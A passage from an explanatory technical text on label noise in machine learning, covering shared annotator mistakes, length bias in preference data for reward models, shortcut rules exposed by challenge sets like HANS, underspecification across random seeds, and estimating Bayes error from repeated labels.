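$$\epsilon_{ijt} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of item $j$, $\rho_i$ is the lasting tendency of annotator $i$ (not a flip rate), and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is a momentary slip on occasion $t$. Items varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale, compared with 0.30 for annotators and 0.22 for occasions.

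Whether ambiguous items had more label errors than others depended on how Chew and colleagues defined an error. When they scored each label against the consensus, the odds of an error were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others. When they scored it against the annotator's own later judgement, the odds on ambiguous items were only 0.68 times those on others. They identified the ambiguous items from the same annotations, so the ninefold figure is partly circular. Still, the reversal suggests that annotators stand by many of the labels that a majority vote would count as noise.

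### Mistakes that annotators share

An annotator who believes that bison are cows will also stand by the label "cow" when reviewing it. If every annotator makes the same mistake, the consensus is wrong too, so neither the review in VariErr NLI nor a comparison with the consensus can detect it.

Collecting more labels makes this worse. Suppose five people label every photograph and the developer keeps the majority answer. In world A, where each person slips 12% of the time, the majority is wrong on 1.4% of photographs. In world D, where each person mistakes a bison for a cow 95% of the time, the majority is wrong on 99.9% of the bison. Two annotators agree on 79% of photographs in world A and 99% in world D, so a developer who judged label quality by agreement would prefer the labels from world D.

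The formula for measured error also changes, because the model's mistakes and the label's mistakes are no longer independent. In general,

$$m = e + \rho - 2\Pr(\text{model and label both wrong})$$

If the original clerk labels every bison "cow", a model that learns this rule has a true error of 12%. All its mistakes coincide with the clerk's, so its measured error is 0.12 + 0.12 − 0.24 = 0. The Bayes error computed from the clerk's records is also zero. A model that can tell bison from cows has a true error of zero but a measured error of 12%, so a developer who compared the two models by measured error would discard the correct one. If a larger model began to reproduce the clerk's mistakes after a plateau, the fall in measured error would look like progress.

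Theory published since 2021 shows that a better training method cannot solve this without further information. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, consider the inputs on which the most probable recorded label differs from the most probable correct one. If such inputs make up a share $\epsilon$ of the data and there are $K$ classes, the worst-case excess error of any method trained only on recorded labels is at least $\frac{K-1}{K}\epsilon$. For world D that is 6%, the excess error from guessing on every bison, and even guessing there would require knowing which photographs are suspect.

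Real benchmarks contain mistakes of this kind. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used test sets. A trained model flagged items whose labels looked improbable. Five crowdworkers then reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where they reviewed only a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. About half of the flagged labels were wrong, which put the average error rate at at least 3.3%. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images. The true number is probably much higher, because experts who checked a sample of the unflagged images found fault with 16% of the labels.

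Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 existing models on the ImageNet images for which the workers had agreed on a different label. The large model NASNet ranked first against the original, wrong labels but 29th against the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. Random labeling errors could not produce this pattern, since no model can predict them on images it has not seen. The larger models must have learned regularities in how people mislabel images.

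The ranking hardly changed on the whole test set because these images are only about 3% of it. Raising their share to 9% put ResNet-18 ahead of the larger ResNet-50. Northcutt and colleagues did not determine the cause. Large models may fit the mistakes in the training labels more closely, or developers may have chosen designs that scored well on the faulty test labels.

The way the images were chosen may also exaggerate the reversal. A ResNet-50 flagged the candidate images, and an image entered the comparison only if the workers preferred the model's label to the original. That favours models whose predictions are similar to the flagging model's, and a ResNet-50 came second on the corrected labels. A fairer comparison would use images that people picked without help from any of the competing models.

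### A taste for longer answers

Developers of language models also train on human choices. Annotators see two responses to the same request and pick the better one, and a reward model learns to score responses so that the chosen ones score higher. In the usual version, the probability that people prefer response $A$ to response $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. A language model then trains to produce responses that score well, so a fault in the labels can end up in how it writes.

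*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes in two such datasets. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other, not counting pairs where everyone saw at most a slight difference. The researchers read samples of the divided pairs and assigned causes, sometimes several to a pair. A difference in length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the divided pairs in the first dataset and 44% in the second. For example, annotators were split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Errors in a response contributed in only 14% and 24% of the divided pairs, respectively.

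Reward models mostly fail to capture this. One widely used model gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 84% on pairs where annotators agreed, and still 76% on pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

Annotators can disagree about length and still favour longer answers on average. Suppose 60% of people prefer the longer of two equally good responses. With one vote per pair, the best prediction of the label is wrong 40% of the time, which looks like heavy noise. With a majority vote among a very large group, the longer response wins every time, so the noise disappears and a modest preference becomes a consistent rule in the labels. Real datasets use a handful of votes, so the effect is weaker. With five votes, the longer response wins 68% of the time.

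It is hard to tell from ordinary data whether annotators prefer length itself, because longer answers often contain more content. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a "consistent but modest" lean towards length in human choices. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) separated style from content by having a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature while keeping the substance. They tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 pairs for each and three human votes per pair.

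Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning was −0.12 for the human votes and +0.36 for a strong reward model. People slightly disliked the padding that the model rewarded. In the reward models' training data, however, annotators had chosen the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two used one. If lists tend to come with better answers, those labels may be sound, and the problem is that the model learned to reward the list itself (a shortcut, the subject of the next section).

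A length correction that treats every preference for a longer answer as bias throws away good labels. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues in which two such corrections lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on requests where annotators wanted the longer response. *One Bias After Another* (2026) avoids this problem by using school mathematics, where an answer can get longer and stay correct. In that test, an older reward model gave wordier answers higher scores, while some recent ones overcorrected and gave them lower scores.

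*BA-DPO* (2026) estimates a separate bias for each annotator instead of one for the whole dataset. This requires a record of who gave each label, which the datasets used for earlier methods lack. Without that record, a developer cannot tell whether annotators disagree with each other about length or are each inconsistent in their own preferences.

### Evidence about a single item

A developer who knows the overall rate of each fault still can't tell which labels are faulty. Nagaraj and colleagues describe a disease that affects 10% of patients and a test that misses 10% of cases. Only 1% of results are wrong, but any negative result could be one of them. To tell whether a particular label is faulty, the developer needs more evidence about that item.

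| State of the label | Same annotator, asked again later | Other annotators | Annotator rereads own reason | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random slip | Usually changes it | Mostly give a different label | Rejects it | Contradicts it |
| Ambiguous input | May keep or change it | Stay divided as more people answer | Usually accepts it | Needs information the input lacks, or has no single answer to find |
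| Biased label | Repeats it | Repeat it | Accepts it | Contradicts it |
| Correct label | Repeats it | Repeat it | Accepts it | Confirms it |

A few extra labels can distinguish a slip from an ambiguous input if the vote is lopsided. Suppose a photograph is labelled "cow" and five new annotators, who each slip 12% of the time, look at it. If the original label was a slip, all five will contradict it with probability 53%. If the photograph is so ambiguous that each annotator is equally likely to choose or reject "cow", that probability is 3%. A three-to-two vote against the label is much less informative, because its probability is 10% after a slip and 31% for the ambiguous photograph, which favours ambiguity by only a factor of three.

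Adding more votes from the same pool of annotators will not distinguish a biased label from a correct one. That requires a source that does not share the mistake, such as a zoologist or the farm's own records for the photograph of the bison. Giving annotators time to look things up can also help. The experts who reviewed ImageNet researched unfamiliar classes and spent 67 seconds per image, while crowdworkers spent five. On the same flagged images, the experts decided more often than the crowdworkers that neither the original label nor the model's alternative was right.

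When annotators choose between two responses, there may be no independent source to check the label against, because the label records their preference. The developer can still change the feature suspected of biasing the choice and ask again. If an annotator chose the longer response, an editor can pad the shorter one with empty phrases until it is longer. An annotator who switches to the padded response was probably choosing by length.

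## Wrong rules that ordinary test error does not reveal

A model can learn a wrong rule even if every label is correct, as the grass model does in world C. A wrong rule, or systematic misgeneralization, matches the intended rule on most inputs that resemble the training data but fails consistently on an identifiable kind of input.

Overfitting is a different problem. A model overfits when it fits accidents of its particular training set, for example by memorising one mislabelled photograph. New data do not repeat those accidents, so test error ends up higher than training error. A grass model shows no such gap, because grass predicts cows as well in the test set as in the training set. Anyone who knows the model's rule can also predict which photographs it will get wrong, whereas the clerk's slips in world A are random.

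### Rules that agree wherever the test set has data

Take two rules, $f$ and $g$, and let $D$ be the set of inputs on which their answers differ. On every other input they are right or wrong together, whatever the label. If $P$ is the source of both the training and the test data, then

$$|\text{error}_P(f) - \text{error}_P(g)| \le P(D)$$

If "cow" and "grass" always go together in a source $P$, the set $D$ of inputs on which the two rules disagree has probability $P(D) = 0$, so no test set from that source can separate them. If instead one input in 10,000 falls in $D$, a test set of 10,000 items has a 37% chance of containing none of them. In use, the inputs may come from another source $Q$, where the gap between the two rules' error rates can be as large as $Q(D)$, which may be close to 100%.

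MNLI, one of the two natural language inference datasets behind ChaosNLI, is a real example. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) counted the training items in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Of these, 2,139 were labeled "entailment" and 241 were not. The crude rule "if the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, answer entailment" is therefore right on 90% of the items it applies to, and its counterexamples make up 0.06% of the 391,722 training items. At that rate, the usual evaluation set of 9,815 items would contain about six counterexamples, and a model that failed on all of them would lose 0.06 percentage points of accuracy.

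### One hundred models with nearly the same score

To test how much such a small loss can hide, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, took 100 identical copies of BERT, a language model already trained on general text, and trained each one further on MNLI. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the MNLI development set, which was not used in training. On average, two models gave the same answer on 93.1% of the items.

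The researchers also tested the models on HANS, a dataset built from sentence templates to detect reliance on three crude rules. The first, lexical overlap, is that a premise entails any hypothesis made entirely from its words. The second is that a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words, and the third is that it entails any complete grammatical part of itself. For each rule, HANS has five sentence patterns where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. The only answers are entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would score 50%.

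| Test items | Lowest of 100 models | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, lexical overlap rule gives the right answer | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| HANS, lexical overlap rule gives the wrong answer | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66.2% |
| – extra phrase after the subject | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| – passive turned into active | 0% | 1% | 4% |

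A swap item pairs a premise such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" with the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor." One model got every such item wrong and another got two thirds of them right, although their MNLI scores were at most 1.2 points apart.

Noise cannot explain a score of 0%. The templates fix the correct answers, so there are no annotation errors, and a model that guessed would be right half the time. To score 0%, a model has to answer "entailment" every time, as it would if it followed the overlap rule.

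The passive items are a real case of retrained models agreeing on a wrong rule. No model got more than 4% of them right, so a developer who compared the 100 runs on those items would have found that they almost always agreed.

### The 526 items that every model missed

All 100 models answered 6,526 of the 9,815 MNLI items correctly and 526 incorrectly. A typical model made about 1,550 mistakes, so the shared ones account for roughly a third of its errors. If the mistakes had been independent, the 100 models would almost never have all missed the same item, so the shared mistakes must come from the items, the labels or something the models have in common.

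McCoy and colleagues found examples of both irreducible error and systematic misgeneralization. In one item, the premise gives the share of a hospital company's beds that are empty. The hypothesis attributes that figure to a report, which the premise never mentions, yet the item is labeled "entailment". That label is arguably wrong, and 100 models that had learned the right rule would all appear to fail on it. In another item, a man leaves one horse behind and borrows a second, and the hypothesis swaps the horses' names, which changes the meaning but keeps nearly all the words. McCoy and colleagues count the models' failure on such items as further evidence that they use the overlap rule.

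Other items in the group need counting or everyday knowledge, such as the length of a forearm. At least one has no obvious difficulty, yet the models misclassified the entailment from "Clearly, yes" to "Obviously, the answer is yes". The paper does not report how many of the 526 items are of each kind. Items that every model gets wrong are therefore worth reading, but unanimous failure does not show whether the label or the models are wrong.

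### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave the general problem its name. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models with about equally good scores on held-out data from the training source. Choices that nobody makes for a reason, such as the random seed, then determine how the model behaves elsewhere. (The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices.)

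Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic. In a population of $N$ people, with $S$ still susceptible and $I$ infected, the number of infected people changes as

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I - \frac{I}{D}$$

where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is now the average number of days that a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. The early data determine that difference and nothing more. Suppose it is 0.2 per day. A transmission rate of 0.3 with 10 infectious days fits, and so does a rate of 0.7 with 2 infectious days. With the first pair of values, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak. With the second, about 4.5% is. Held-out data from the same early weeks would not help to choose between them.

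D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in real genetic data. They built 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so each model used a different representative of each cluster. The models performed about equally well on British test subjects but varied much more on subjects classed as non-British. A model's rank in the British group was only weakly related to its rank in the other (a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would be perfect).

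D'Amour and colleagues describe structural failures as another source of wrong rules besides underspecification. In a structural failure, a misleading feature predicts the label so well that the desired rule cannot get the best score on the training source, so retraining should produce the same defect every time. In an underspecified problem, a good rule may be among the top scorers, but the developer cannot identify it by test score. To establish underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues look for a large spread in models' scores on a test outside the training source. The ordinary score must not predict this spread, and the spread must reflect systematic differences between the models.

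World C fits neither description neatly. A model that recognised cows would make no errors on the test set, compared with the grass model's 12%, but the developer has trained only the grass model and so has nothing to compare it with.

### Variation in newer models

McCoy and colleagues suspected that the models would vary even more if BERT's original training were also repeated. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, repeated it 25 times. On HANS items where the correct answer is non-entailment, models from the same original training run agreed 88.3% of the time, and models from different runs agreed 81.9% of the time. On MNLI, the figures were 93.6% and 90.1%.

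In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found the same pattern in newer architectures. They adapted a speech recogniser built on a language model with 2 billion parameters (adjustable weights), using 460 hours of clean recordings and six random seeds. On held-out recordings from the same collection, the runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On a different collection, Common Voice, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed with the lowest error on the original collection had the highest error. With an 8-billion-parameter version and three seeds, the largest differences were 0.06 points on the original collection and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

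The seed also changed how unequally the recogniser performed across groups of speakers. This effect grew when the researchers increased the training data from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech, but weakened when they added harder recordings to reach 960 hours. They could not establish whether the amount or the variety of data made the difference.

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 models on statements about distances and other relations between cities in a small artificial world. The models were identical except for the seed, and their final training losses all fell within the same 5% band. Yang and Park then taught every model to compute the angle between two lines that join cities, using examples with all four cities in the Americas or all four elsewhere. The median model reached 89% accuracy on new examples of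 that kind, but accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% on examples that mixed the two regions. Choosing models by their loss would not have helped, because the 27 with the lowest loss included only 2 of the 15 that generalised best, about as many as a random draw would give.

The difference came from how the models represented the cities internally. In a separate version of the experiment, supplying each city's true coordinates raised accuracy on mixed examples from 17% to 90%, while supplying shuffled coordinates left it at 17%. Yang and Park also tried to repair two poor models by training them to imitate a good one. Imitating its outputs on the original text left their later accuracy on mixed examples at about 7%, while imitating its internal representation raised it to 28% and 27%. A poor model can therefore come to answer more like a good one on the original text without generalising as well.

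These models are all small enough to retrain many times, so the experiments do not show how much the largest current models would vary. Ordinary test scores are not always stable either. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) trained models with five seeds on standard language tasks, and the variance in accuracy was 0.07 on QQP but 12.83 on COPA. When ordinary scores already vary that much, a spread in scores on other data is weaker evidence that the models learned different rules.

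### Challenge sets and minimal edits

To find out which rule a model follows, a developer needs a challenge set, which is a collection of inputs on which the candidate rules give different answers. *Lost in Inference* (2024) describes how HANS generates these inputs from templates, while for Adversarial NLI people wrote hypotheses to fool an existing model and other people checked the labels of the hypotheses that fooled it. Templates test one suspected rule at a time, with known answers. Human writers can find failures that nobody suspected, but a developer can't tell from a failure on one of their items which rule caused it, and the failure may still come from ambiguity in the item.

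A good challenge set also includes items that the suspected rule gets right. A model that answered "non-entailment" to everything would score 100% on the half of HANS that the rule gets wrong, and without the other half it would appear to understand grammar.

Zhang and Pavlick checked that HANS detects the word-overlap rule, as intended. They further trained models based on the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama-2 on generated data in which every item labelled "entailment" had full word overlap and no other item did. The models' accuracy on the HANS items that contradict the rule fell towards zero. Training on generated data without this deliberate selection did not consistently strengthen the rule, although the researchers had expected it to.

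A minimal edit changes one feature of an existing input and leaves the rest alone. D'Amour and colleagues use the term "contrastive evaluation" for comparing a model's answers before and after such an edit. For the cow classifier, an editor could take 200 clear photographs of cows on grass and replace the grass with sand. The grass model would change its answer on all 200, while a model that recognises cows would change none. The test works even if the recorded labels are unreliable, because it compares the model's answers with each other and the editor knows that the cow is still there.

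An edit can mislead if it leaves traces, such as a visible outline around the cow, and the model reacts to those instead. A developer can check for this by using the same tool to replace the grass with different grass. Passing the original test shows only that the model does not rely on grass. It may still rely on fences, and the test will not reveal this unless someone thinks to edit the fences.

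### A shortcut that predicts the clerk's mistakes

Noise and a wrong rule can be rival explanations for the same errors, but noise can also cause a model to learn a wrong rule. Suppose half the photographs show a cow, and the clerk flips 12% of the labels at random, as in world A. Suppose also that the clerk's software prints a small stamp in the corner of each photograph recorded as "cow", but wrongly omits or adds the stamp on 8% of photographs.

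A model that looks only for the stamp matches more of the recorded labels (92%) than a model that recognises every cow (88%), because the stamp follows the clerk's record, including the clerk's mistakes.

| Rule | Matches the recorded labels | Matches the truth | Matches the truth on new photographs without stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the cow | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Look for the stamp | 92% | 82% | 50% |

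The wrong rule gets the better test score, with about 800 errors on 10,000 test photographs compared with about 1,200 for the right rule. A larger test set would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

A classifier that used both clues would do no better than one that used only the stamp. A photograph of a cow can lack a stamp in two ways. Either the clerk labels it correctly and the software fails to add the stamp, with probability 0.88 × 0.08 ≈ 0.07, or the clerk mislabels it and the software works, with probability 0.12 × 0.92 ≈ 0.11. The second is more likely, so the best guess at the label is "no cow", which agrees with the stamp. The best guess also follows the stamp in the other cases, so the Bayes error is exactly 8%.

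A developer who correctly estimated the lowest possible error would therefore find that the stamp model had reached it and had zero reducible error, even though it had learned the wrong rule. Cropping out the corner of each photograph would raise the Bayes error from 8% to 12% and force the model to rely on the animal.

D'Amour and colleagues cite a case of this kind, in which a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have used information that the photograph lacks, so the marks can improve predictions of the recorded diagnosis beyond what the skin alone allows. But the marks would be missing if the network were used on patients before a doctor had examined them.

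### Memorised noise can favour an ordinary shortcut

Grass is unrelated to the clerk's slips, so it cannot have a lower measured error than the right rule, as the stamp does. A shortcut that matches the true label with probability $s$ has a true error of $1-s$. By the earlier formula for independent flips at rate $\rho$, its measured error is $(1-s)(1-2\rho)$ higher than the right rule's.

Label noise shrinks the right rule's lead over the wrong one but does not reverse it. For grass, with $s = 0.88$, the lead is 12 points without noise, 9.1 points when 12% of labels are wrong, and 2.4 points when 40% are.

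Training on a limited dataset can still reverse the choice. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) shows this for a linear model with far more weights than training examples. Such a model can reach zero training error by using the right features and memorising the mislabelled items, or by using the shortcut and memorising every item that the shortcut gets wrong. It memorises items using nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task but differ from item to item. With $n$ training items, the model has to memorise $n(1-s)(1-2\rho)$ more items if it uses the shortcut than if it uses the right rule. For the grass shortcut and 10,000 photographs, that is 1,200 more items without noise and 912 more with 12% of labels flipped.

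Gradient descent, the usual training method, tends to find the solution with the smallest weights. Their theorem says that, with high probability, the shortcut solution has weights no larger than the right one if

$$\|w_{\text{right}}\|^2 - \|w_{\text{shortcut}}\|^2 \;\ge\; n(1-s)(1-2\rho)\,C$$

The left side measures how much more weight the right features need than the shortcut does. The constant $C$ is the average weight needed to memorise one item. More noise or a stronger shortcut lowers the right side, which makes the condition easier to meet. More data makes it harder to meet, because the shortcut solution has to memorise every additional beach cow as an exception.

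The result needs several conditions:

- The right features must separate the classes perfectly before anyone adds noise.
- The noise must be random.
- The model must be linear and large enough to memorise every wrong label.
- The right features must be at least as costly to use as the shortcut.

Qiao and Low ran a simulation that met these conditions, with 1,000 training items and a shortcut that was right 99% of the time. When trained on clean labels, the model was almost perfect even on items that contradicted the shortcut. As they added noise, its error on those items rose much faster than its error on the rest.

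They then asked whether domain generalization methods, which aim to make a model work on data from new sources, resist this effect. Some of these methods use training data divided by source and penalise features whose reliability differs between sources. Memorised labels are not reliable across sources, so the penalty also discourages memorising. On images of digits with colour as the shortcut, two such methods clearly beat ordinary training once many labels were wrong.

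The advantage disappeared on real photographs. In one test, networks had to identify the type of bird, and the land or water background served as the shortcut. Flipping 10% of the training labels lowered the accuracy of ordinary training on the worst combination of bird and background from 86.7% to 61.4%. The best of the other methods reached 61.9%. Qiao and Low suggest that networks already trained on other images need fewer training steps and so memorise less. They add that the shortcut in a real dataset may be no easier to learn than the right feature, in which case the theorem's condition may not hold.

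### When higher test accuracy goes with lower accuracy elsewhere

Among models trained for the same task, those with higher accuracy in-distribution usually have higher accuracy out-of-distribution too, and developers often rely on this pattern. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found conditions that reverse it.

In one experiment, networks learned to tell digits below 5 from the rest. Some labels were flipped at random, each digit was given a colour correlated with its label, and training continued until the networks made no errors on the training data. The out-of-distribution test used correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. With no flipped labels or 15% flipped, networks that did better on test data from the training source also did better on the out-of-distribution data. At 20% and 25%, the relation was negative. At 25%, accuracy was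 around 81% on test data from the training source and around 42% on the out-of-distribution data, which is worse than guessing.

A second experiment compared more than 400 networks trained on satellite images in 30 classes, with geographic region as the shortcut. Networks that had memorised noisy labels showed the negative relation. Those trained on clean labels showed a positive one, so the shortcut without label noise was not enough to reverse it. Networks that trained on noisy labels but stopped before memorising them all also showed a positive relation, though a weaker one.

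Their theorem explains how memorising could do this. It concerns a linear classifier whose inputs contain a few signal features, which determine the correct label, and many nuisance features. The new data differ from the old only in the nuisance features. Let $k$ be the number of nuisance features to which the classifier gives non-zero weight. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Each of those weights has a size between $\tau$ and $M$.
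- The average shift in the nuisance features pushes against the classifier's weights, with a strength of at least $a$ per unit of weight.
- The classifier's margins, meaning the scores by which it places inputs in the positive class, are at most $m$, where $m \le \tau a k$.

If the shifts in different features are also independent, with a spread set by $\sigma$, then the probability that the shift changes the answer on a given positive input is at least

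$$1 - e^{-\Gamma}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{k\,(\tau a - m/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}$$

For example, when $\tau = M = 0.1$, $a = 0.5$, $m = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, the guaranteed failure rate rises from 22% with 50 nuisance features in use to 99% with 100.

Label noise matters because the signal features cannot reproduce a wrong label. The classifier has to put weight on nuisance features to fit one, and it needs more of that weight when there are more wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for the smallest-weight solution in a simple linear problem. However, the proof gives a lower limit for the largest nuisance weight, and the main theorem requires one for the smallest non-zero weight. Simulations support the missing step. In a problem with 300 features, only one of which was signal, both the number and the average size of the nuisance weights rose with the noise.

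In the simulations with noisy labels, the relation between the two accuracies also depended on the direction of the shift. It was negative when the shift pointed almost directly against the classifier's weights and became positive as the angle between them approached 90 degrees. A relaxed version of the theorem allows some inputs to have large margins and the shift to mix directions, but its guarantee is correspondingly weaker.

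The two theories appear to disagree about whether a larger dataset helps. In the simulations by Sanyal and colleagues, a larger noisy dataset raised accuracy on the training source but lowered it on the shifted data, because it contained more wrong labels to memorise. In the analysis by Qiao and Low, a larger dataset reduces reliance on the shortcut. The results differ because the two papers study different changes between training and use. Qiao and Low change how common the exceptions to the shortcut are, and extra data supply more of these exceptions to learn from. Sanyal and colleagues shift the nuisance features themselves, and extra data make the classifier depend on more of those features.

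Both mechanisms require the model to memorise wrong labels, which a developer can partly check. If training error is close to zero on labels known to contain 12% random flips, the model must have memorised most of the flipped labels. Choosing between such models by test score is risky, because the highest scorer may do worst on new data.

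## Estimating the lowest possible error from repeated labels

If a photograph classifier has stalled at 12% error, its developer could tell how much of that error is reducible by comparing it with the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could achieve. The developer can estimate the Bayes error by having several people label each photograph and measuring how often they disagree. A single label per photograph doesn't show how often another labeller would have chosen differently.

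Let $c_i$ be the probability that photograph $i$ gets the label "cow". This is the photograph's soft label. With two classes, the Bayes error is the average of the smaller class probability, so Ishida and colleagues estimate it directly from the soft labels of $n$ items:

$$\text{estimated Bayes error} = \frac{\min(c_1,\, 1-c_1) + \dots + \min(c_n,\, 1-c_n)}{n}$$

If equally careless clerks label every photograph again, exact soft labels give the known lowest possible error, which is 12% in worlds A and B and zero in world C.

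The calculation does not use a classifier. Training one to find the Bayes error would mean learning the best answer for every possible photograph, when only a single number is needed. The formula does not include the photographs, so their size and complexity do not affect the estimate's accuracy. With exact soft labels for 10,000 randomly chosen items, the estimate has at least a 95% chance of being within 0.7 percentage points of the true value. A hospital could compute it from its doctors' stated confidence in each diagnosis without storing any patient data.

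### Few labels make the floor look too low

Nobody has exact soft labels, so the usual substitute is the share of $m$ annotators who chose "cow", which biases the estimate downward. If a dark photograph in world B gets three labels, each a coin flip, all three agree with probability 1/4, and the photograph contributes zero to the average. Otherwise they split two to one, and it contributes 1/3. Its expected contribution is 1/4 instead of 1/2, so the expected estimate for world B is 6%, half the true value.

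| Labels per photograph | Expected estimate, world A | Expected estimate, world B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| 50 | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| 200 | 12.0% | 11.3% |
| True Bayes error | 12% | 12% |

The bias is smaller in world A because the clerks lean strongly towards one label, and the minority rarely becomes a majority by chance. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, proved that the estimate is never too high on average. For an item with true probability $q$, they also showed that the expected shortfall is at most

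$$\min\left\{\frac{q(1-q)}{|2q-1|\,m},\ \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2m}}\right\}$$

When $q$ is far from one half, doubling the number of labels halves the first term. When $q$ is one half, only the second term applies, and halving it takes four times as many labels. A developer with few labels will therefore overstate how much of the model's error is reducible, most of all when the cause is ambiguity.

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, the best-known dataset with many labels per item, in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. About 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 images in the test set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Ushio and colleagues merged the ten classes into two, animals and everything else, and showed that the bias in the estimated Bayes error was at most 0.00276. An earlier bound on the bias, 0.557, was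 useless because a two-class Bayes error cannot exceed 0.5.

The new figure depends on a questionable upper limit on the Bayes error. Ushio and colleagues used 0.05%, the error of a Vision Transformer (a type of image-recognition network) on the original CIFAR-10 labels. The CIFAR-10H annotators disagreed more than that, so 0.05% is not an upper limit for their labels. With a limit of 1%, the formula allows a bias of 1.4 percentage points.

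### From 38% irreducible to more than 100%

Most datasets have far fewer than 50 labels per item. GoEmotions, a collection of online comments labelled for emotion, has 3.4 on average. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, used it to measure how much the choice of estimator matters. The study reports the ratio

$$R = \frac{\text{estimated irreducible error}}{\text{classifier's error}}$$

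Inoshita calls this ratio "reachability". It is the share of the classifier's error that no model could remove, not a measure of accuracy. The main classifier sorted comments into seven emotion groups and was wrong 38.8% of the time when scored against one randomly chosen annotator's label for each comment.

Using the annotators' shares without correction gave an $R$ of about 0.52. $R$ fell to 0.38 when Inoshita removed the disagreement that a statistical model attributed to careless annotators. Estimators that correct for the small number of labels gave values between 0.90 and 1.03. The share of the classifier's error that was reducible therefore ranged from most of it to none, depending on the estimator. A ratio above 1 would mean that the classifier had beaten the best possible classifier. Inoshita treats such a ratio as a warning that the estimate is too high or that test labels have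 leaked into training, not as a sign of superhuman skill.

The low values are partly due to the study's design. Inoshita split each comment's annotators into two groups, one for estimating the floor and one for scoring the classifier. The split keeps the same accidental votes from affecting both numbers, but leaves only about two labels per comment for estimating the floor, which increases the downward bias.

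For GoEmotions, Inoshita accepts only that at least about 33% of the classifier's error is irreducible, because even the lowest estimate supports this. The ratio of irreducible to total error also depends on the classifier. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model given eight worked examples, was wrong 52.6% of the time. Against the same floors, its ratio was 0.29 at the low end and 0.73 with one of the corrections, compared with 0.39 and 0.99 for the main classifier. A low ratio can therefore reflect a poor classifier rather than a less ambiguous task.

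### When annotators and model see different pictures

Ishida and colleagues compared the CIFAR-10H estimate with the Vision Transformer's error after merging the ten classes into two in four ways. In all four, the Vision Transformer's error was below the estimated Bayes error, which is impossible if both numbers refer to the same labels.

They first suspected that the network had benefited from test images that also occur in the training data. Its error rose slightly on a version of the test set without these duplicates and much more on a newly collected test set, but it stayed below the estimate.

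This happened because the two sets of labels were collected differently. CIFAR-10 was built by searching the web for each class name, shrinking the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels, and asking people to remove the mistakes. The original label therefore reflects what the full picture showed. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken picture and had to choose among ten classes, so they were less certain. Their disagreement sets a lower limit on the error in predicting how people label the shrunken picture, but the network was predicting the original label. Since the network also saw only the shrunken pictures, the pixels must contain information that people do not pick up.

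To make the network's error comparable with the estimate, Ishida and colleagues scored the network against labels drawn at random from the CIFAR-10H votes. If 80% of annotators call an image an animal, even a perfect model is then wrong on it 20% of the time. Scored this way, the network's error was about equal to the estimate or slightly above it. They repeated the comparison on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of clothing. The estimated Bayes error was 3.48%, and an ordinary network had an error of 3.85%.

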